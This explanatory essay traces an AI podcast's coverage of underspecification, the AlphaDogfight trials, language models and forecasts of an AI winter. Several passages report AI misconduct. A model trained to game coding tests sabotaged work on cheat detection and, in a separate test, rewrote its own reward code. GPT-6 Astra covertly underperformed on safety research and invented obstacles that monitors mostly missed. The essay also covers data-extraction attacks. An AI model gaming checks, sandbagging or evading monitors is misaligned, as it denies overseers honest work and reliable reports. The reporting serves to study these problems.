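A test can fail to capture what the designers wanted even when there is no reward to game. In an episode that CNA dates to December 4, 2020, the hosts discussed *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a paper by 40 researchers, most of them at Google, on why models that pass their tests behave badly in use. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test examples held back from training. Which model the engineers get depends on accidents, such as the random starting weights.

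They begin with a simple model of an epidemic in which infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, so a planner couldn't use that data to choose between their forecasts. Yet about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5 percent in the second.

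To see whether the same thing happens in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times with the same photographs and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Then they tested all 50 versions on ordinary pictures and harder ones.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Spread between networks (standard deviation) |
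|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The fall in average accuracy is ordinary brittleness, while the last column shows underspecification. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but the spread between their scores was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated ones, so a network's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the harder pictures. A larger model trained on far more data varied less on pixelated pictures but more when the contrast changed.

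Google's medical software had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease and tested them on scans from a type of camera not used in training. The versions differed more on those scans than on the standard test. An armed force that fits a new sensor to an old drone is in much the same position as a clinic with a new camera.

For a buyer, this means that test results apply only to the trained network that was tested. If the contractor retrains it, even with the same data and code, somebody has to test it again. The tests also have to cover each condition that matters, because a good overall score is little evidence of how the network performs in any one of them. D'Amour and colleagues were encouraged by results suggesting that engineers can require better behavior in those conditions without giving up ordinary accuracy.

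### The simulated dogfight

CNA's *Underbyte*, the summary of that December episode, also mentions that DARPA had chosen five teams for the next phase of its Air Combat Evolution program. The hosts had already devoted an episode, *Highway to the Danger Zone*, to the program's contest on August 20, 2020, in which an AI agent from Heron Systems, a Maryland contractor, beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights.

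Eight teams had entered the contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Their agents first flew against five adversary programs, according to *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020). Heron's agent beat the other teams' agents before it met the pilot, who wore a virtual reality headset and never got a valid shot. Heron's vice president told Overt Defense in *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the agent had stopped improving until the company switched to PPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes behavior in small steps. The company then trained it in a league of competing agents, much as DeepMind had done for the video game StarCraft.

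The agent often won by flying straight at its opponent and firing accurately as the two planes closed. Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so the pilot faced a tactic his training had ruled out. A collision that would only lose a round in the simulator could destroy two aircraft and kill two people in the air.

The simulation also gave the agent the opponent's exact position and movement at every moment. A real aircraft has to estimate these from radar, cameras and other sensors, which can be late, wrong or jammed. The planes had only guns, and the simulator counted damage when the opponent was within range and inside a narrow cone in front of the plane's nose. There were no wingmen or clouds, and no doubt about who the enemy was. The human pilot was also at a disadvantage because a headset gives less information than a cockpit and none of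 the physical sensations of flight.

Unlike the boat, Heron's agent did not game its reward. It won DARPA's contest by DARPA's rules, but those rules left out much of what an air force wants, including the safe return of the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the trials, says they were meant to build trust in autonomous systems for air combat. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce excellent aim and unexpected tactics, but it gives a pilot little reason to trust the agent in a real fight.

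CNA's *All Good Things* reports that in December 2022 AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 12 tests lasting more than 17 hours. In April 2024 DARPA announced that the aircraft had flown practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and the agents had to follow the same safety rules as human pilots. These flights show that the method works outside a simulator after a great deal of extra engineering. DARPA did not disclose who won, and practice against a cooperative opponent is weak evidence of how the agents would perform against an enemy looking for their weaknesses.

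### Reward gaming in language models

Reward gaming has since become a common problem in AI systems that write software. Developers often reward these systems when their programs pass automatic tests. A system can earn that reward by writing a correct program, or by writing one that detects the tests and returns the expected answers.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it cheats in this way. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks of the kind used to train Claude, Anthropic's model, where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write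 software to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

A model that ends the test early produces the signal of success without doing the task, much like the card in front of the camera. This does not settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner, because the model may be repeating a trick that training strengthened, without having reward as its goal. In 2024 Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step toward rewriting its own reward code, and the model did so in fewer than one trial in a hundred. That result supports Turner's view for the models of the time, but it cannot refute Cohen's argument, which concerns much more capable agents.

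The term "reward hacking" adds to the confusion. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects to using it when OpenAI's o3 lies or cheats for a user, because a model receives no reward in ordinary use. Rewards in training may have caused the cheating, but an example from ordinary use cannot prove that they did. To find out why a military system had misbehaved, an investigator would need its training records as well as the log of the incident.

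Anthropic's most surprising result was that telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable reduced its wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, even though it went on cheating. The tasks and rewards had not changed, so what the model learned from a reward depended partly on how its instructions described the rewarded behavior.

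## Language models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and the forecast of an AI winter

The hosts began following language models in early 2019, when they covered GPT-2. At the time, probably few of their listeners had used such a program. About three months before ChatGPT appeared, Broyles said that an AI winter might be approaching. In the final episode, four years after the GPT-2 coverage, Ilachinski spent part of the show going through news about ChatGPT.

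### Predicting the next word

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "the convoy crossed the," it might assign 0.25 to "bridge" and 0.20 to "river." If the next word in the original text is "bridge," the error is:

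error = −ln(probability of the actual next token) = −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

Training changes the weights to raise that probability. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be only 0.69. To write new text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

The text itself supplies the right answers, so engineers can train on a large part of the web without anyone labeling it. Training a network to predict text also rewards many other skills. For example, a network that can add will do better at predicting what follows "17 + 25 =" than one that cannot. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed." An obvious weakness of the method is that a common falsehood can be a very good prediction of what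 comes next.

A user can show such a model what to do by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. For example:

```
English to French
sea → mer
boat → bateau
island →
```

The most likely continuation is "île." The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect only this answer. A prompt with an instruction but no examples is called zero-shot, and a prompt with one example is called one-shot.

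### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 could summarize text, answer questions and write coherent paragraphs. In CNA's summary of *A Mind Forever Voyaging Part 1*, the "bigger news" was that OpenAI had released only a less capable version, for fear of misuse. The summary quotes a news site's phrase, "for the good of humanity," and the hosts recommended a video about the controversy. OpenAI released the full model later in 2019. Holding it back had given people some time to prepare, but not much. By June 2021 the hosts were reporting on GPT-Neo, a free imitation of GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI, whose larger version had almost twice as many parameters as the full GPT-2.

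The hosts covered GPT-3 in mid-2020, in an episode listed in CNA's *The GPT Blob*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that it was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested whether a model of that size could do new tasks from the prompt alone. Until then, engineers had usually retrained a model for each task with thousands of labeled examples.

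| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge), accuracy | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage), F1 score | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. GPT-2 had scored 55 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, GPT-3's best result matched or beat those of models trained specifically for the task that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Across 42 benchmarks, examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones. Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. People had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

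That August the hosts returned to GPT-3 to discuss its wider implications and "how it is not an AGI," as CNA's *Elementary, Dear GPT* puts it. They were right that it was not one, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time and kept nothing from one prompt to the next. Broyles finished with a *Star Trek* analogy that CNA called "mostly correct." CNA did not record the analogy, but the episode's title suggests the story in which an engineer asks the ship's computer for an opponent able to defeat the android Data and gets a far more dangerous one than he intended, which is a good example of a badly specified request.

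### Leaked data and automated propaganda

In January 2021 the hosts reported that people could extract personal information from language models, according to CNA's *The Persistence of Memor-E*. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) demonstrated this on GPT-2. The researchers had the model generate a large amount of text, used software to pick out passages it had probably memorized, and checked them by hand. A typical sign of memorization is that the model assigns a high probability to something nobody could guess, such as a particular telephone number.

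Later models had the same weakness. A lecture at Stanford describes an attack that recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200. Developers often delete repeated passages from the training text to reduce memorization. Ntumba reports in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* that researchers at Imperial College London found this does not reliably prevent it. An armed force that trains a model on intelligence reports should therefore restrict access to the model as tightly as it restricts access to the reports.

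In June 2021, the hosts discussed *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of GPT-3 and disinformation by Ben Buchanan and three colleagues at CSET, in an episode listed in CNA's *Someday My 'Nets Will Code*. Buchanan's team identified the kinds of writing a disinformation campaign needs and tested GPT-3 on them. The tests included tweets denying climate change and messages meant to turn Americans against sanctions on China, according to CSET's *Can AI Write Disinformation?*. In a survey, the share of people who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by the researchers.

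The team concluded that such a model could greatly reduce the work of writing disinformation and extend its reach. Because of the selection, the survey measured what a person and GPT-3 could do together. It also measured opinions straight after reading, so it is weak evidence of lasting persuasion. The evidence that a model can produce text in volume is stronger. In mid-2022 the hosts discussed how one YouTuber without state backing, Yannic Kilcher, trained a model on an abusive section of the forum 4chan and used it to publish 15,000 posts there (CNA's *the sentience of the lamdas*).

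### Training from human feedback

A model that predicts web text well may still be a poor assistant. It might follow a question with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. In February 2022 the hosts discussed InstructGPT, OpenAI's remedy for this problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train it.

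1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answered 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. The method was PPO, which Heron Systems had used for its dogfighting agent.

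The scores in the second step have a precise meaning:

probability that a contractor prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices. The reward predicts what some people would prefer, so it can reproduce their mistakes. A contractor who doesn't notice an error may rank a confident wrong answer above a cautious right one. Ouyang and colleagues say the method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

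CNA's *Short Circuit RACER* said that InstructGPT had 100 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 and gave a "user-favored output 70% of the time." This seems to merge two results. Contractors did prefer the small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3. But the figure closest to 70 percent belongs to an InstructGPT model the same size as GPT-3, whose answers contractors preferred 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt and 85 percent when it did not. A month before the episode, Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI's answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* (2022) had described the small model's advantage only as a majority preference. CNA's version could have misled a listener deciding what size of model to buy.

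CNA was right that toxic output remained a problem. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less of it than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, its answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. That was a large improvement, but an intelligence officer could still hardly rely on its summaries.

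### The case for an AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which progress, funding and interest in AI fall away. Broyles believed one might be approaching and that development could slow or even stop, according to *The Race for Autonomy*, CNA's summary of the August 2022 interview in which he called autonomy brittle. The summary does not give his reasons, but the hosts had already covered several arguments for such a forecast, and a year earlier they had discussed AI winters with the hosts of *AI Today*.

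The most detailed argument was about computing power. In July 2020 the hosts discussed *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), which warned that the cost of computing would "soon be constraining" for a range of applications. Its researchers had examined more than 1,000 papers on tasks such as image recognition and translation, according to MIT CSAIL's *The computational limits of deep learning*. In October 2021 the hosts covered an IEEE Spectrum article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, in which Neil Thompson and three colleagues wrote that the cost of improvement "is becoming unsustainable," as Mind Matters (2021) quotes them. The same four had written the 2020 paper, so the article did not independently support it.

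They reason from statistics that making a model k times more accurate takes at least k² times as much data. The model has to grow with the data, so it also needs about k² times as many parameters. The computing needed grows with the product of the two, which gives k⁴. Halving the error should therefore take at least 2⁴ = 16 times as much computing. In practice, Thompson and colleagues found that the exponent was closer to nine, or 2⁹ = 512 times as much.

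In April 2022 the hosts discussed *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning. Marcus thought that larger networks alone would not produce reliable reasoning. One of his examples was the video game NetHack, where a program that manipulated symbols by explicit rules had beaten the best neural networks.

The hosts also covered much evidence against an AI winter, sometimes in the same episode. Just before Marcus's essay, they discussed PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that could draw logical inferences and explain jokes. In late August 2022, the month the interview was republished, they reported that Google's Minerva had dramatically raised the best scores on quantitative reasoning problems, according to CNA. The argument from computing costs was weakest against InstructGPT, which showed that better training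 could make a small model more useful than one over 100 times its size.

### How the hosts covered ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It combined a model from the GPT-3 family with training from human feedback, both of which the hosts had already explained. They first covered it on December 16, as one of more than a dozen items. CNA's *The Kwicker Man* calls it "a spin-off of GPT-3" and adds that Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong.

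In January the hosts reported that Google's executives had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, that New York City schools had blocked it, and that a leading machine learning conference had banned papers written with it (CNA's *EmerGPT*). Two weeks later they discussed how human reviewers had caught only 68 percent of fake research abstracts, and how criminals with no technical experience could use ChatGPT to make malicious software (CNA's *Dr. GPT*). This was sensible coverage for a defense audience, with more attention to errors and misuse than to the program's appeal. CNA did not record whether Broyles changed his mind about an AI winter.

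Specialists were also surprised. According to Amii's *How ChatGPT Ruined Christmas*, AI researcher Alona Fyshe had to rework her TED talk on evaluating language models with only weeks to go.

One of the January items helps explain why forecasting was so hard. Researchers from Google and elsewhere had found that some abilities appear only once a model is large enough. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes a later challenge to this finding, which attributes many of the sudden jumps to harsh scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50 percent of the time and a larger model does so 90 percent of the time. If only perfect answers count, the score stays near zero for the smaller model, at about 3 percent (0.5⁵), and then leaps to about 59 percent (0.9⁵) for the larger one.

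### The forecast after four years

The predicted AI winter did not come. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Anthropic's revenue also rose, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

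Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would become very expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Thompson and colleagues also allowed that methods needing less computing could ease the problem, and engineers found many. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency alone would provide a 512-fold gain in about three and a half years. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different tasks, but it shows how a forecast based on fixed methods could go so wrong.

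Broyles said only that a winter might be coming, and he was talking mainly about autonomous systems, but four years of rapid progress are strong evidence against his forecast. Investors could still lose confidence. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). But a collapse in funding now would follow a major advance in the technology, unlike the winter he described.

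### Reliability and military use

Language models have not become more reliable as quickly as they have become more capable. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

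The model could do the work, so this problem is different from the brittleness Broyles described. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Military planners have reason to worry, since many military tasks could raise ethical doubts too. OpenAI did not test military work, so it is unknown whether the same thing would happen there.

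Defense officials disagreed about language models from the start. The Pentagon's AI chief was "scared to death" of ChatGPT, according to a headline in Defense One, while other leaders were more eager to deploy such tools. One modest use is answering questions about doctrine. Developers have built a system for military users that runs on the user's own device, searches a collection of documents, adds the relevant passages to the prompt and links its answer to them. Users can check the answer against the source, and sensitive questions don't have to go to an outside company's servers.

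More ambitious uses have led to a legal fight. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted the government's argument that a supplier that can influence its models after delivery is a security risk.
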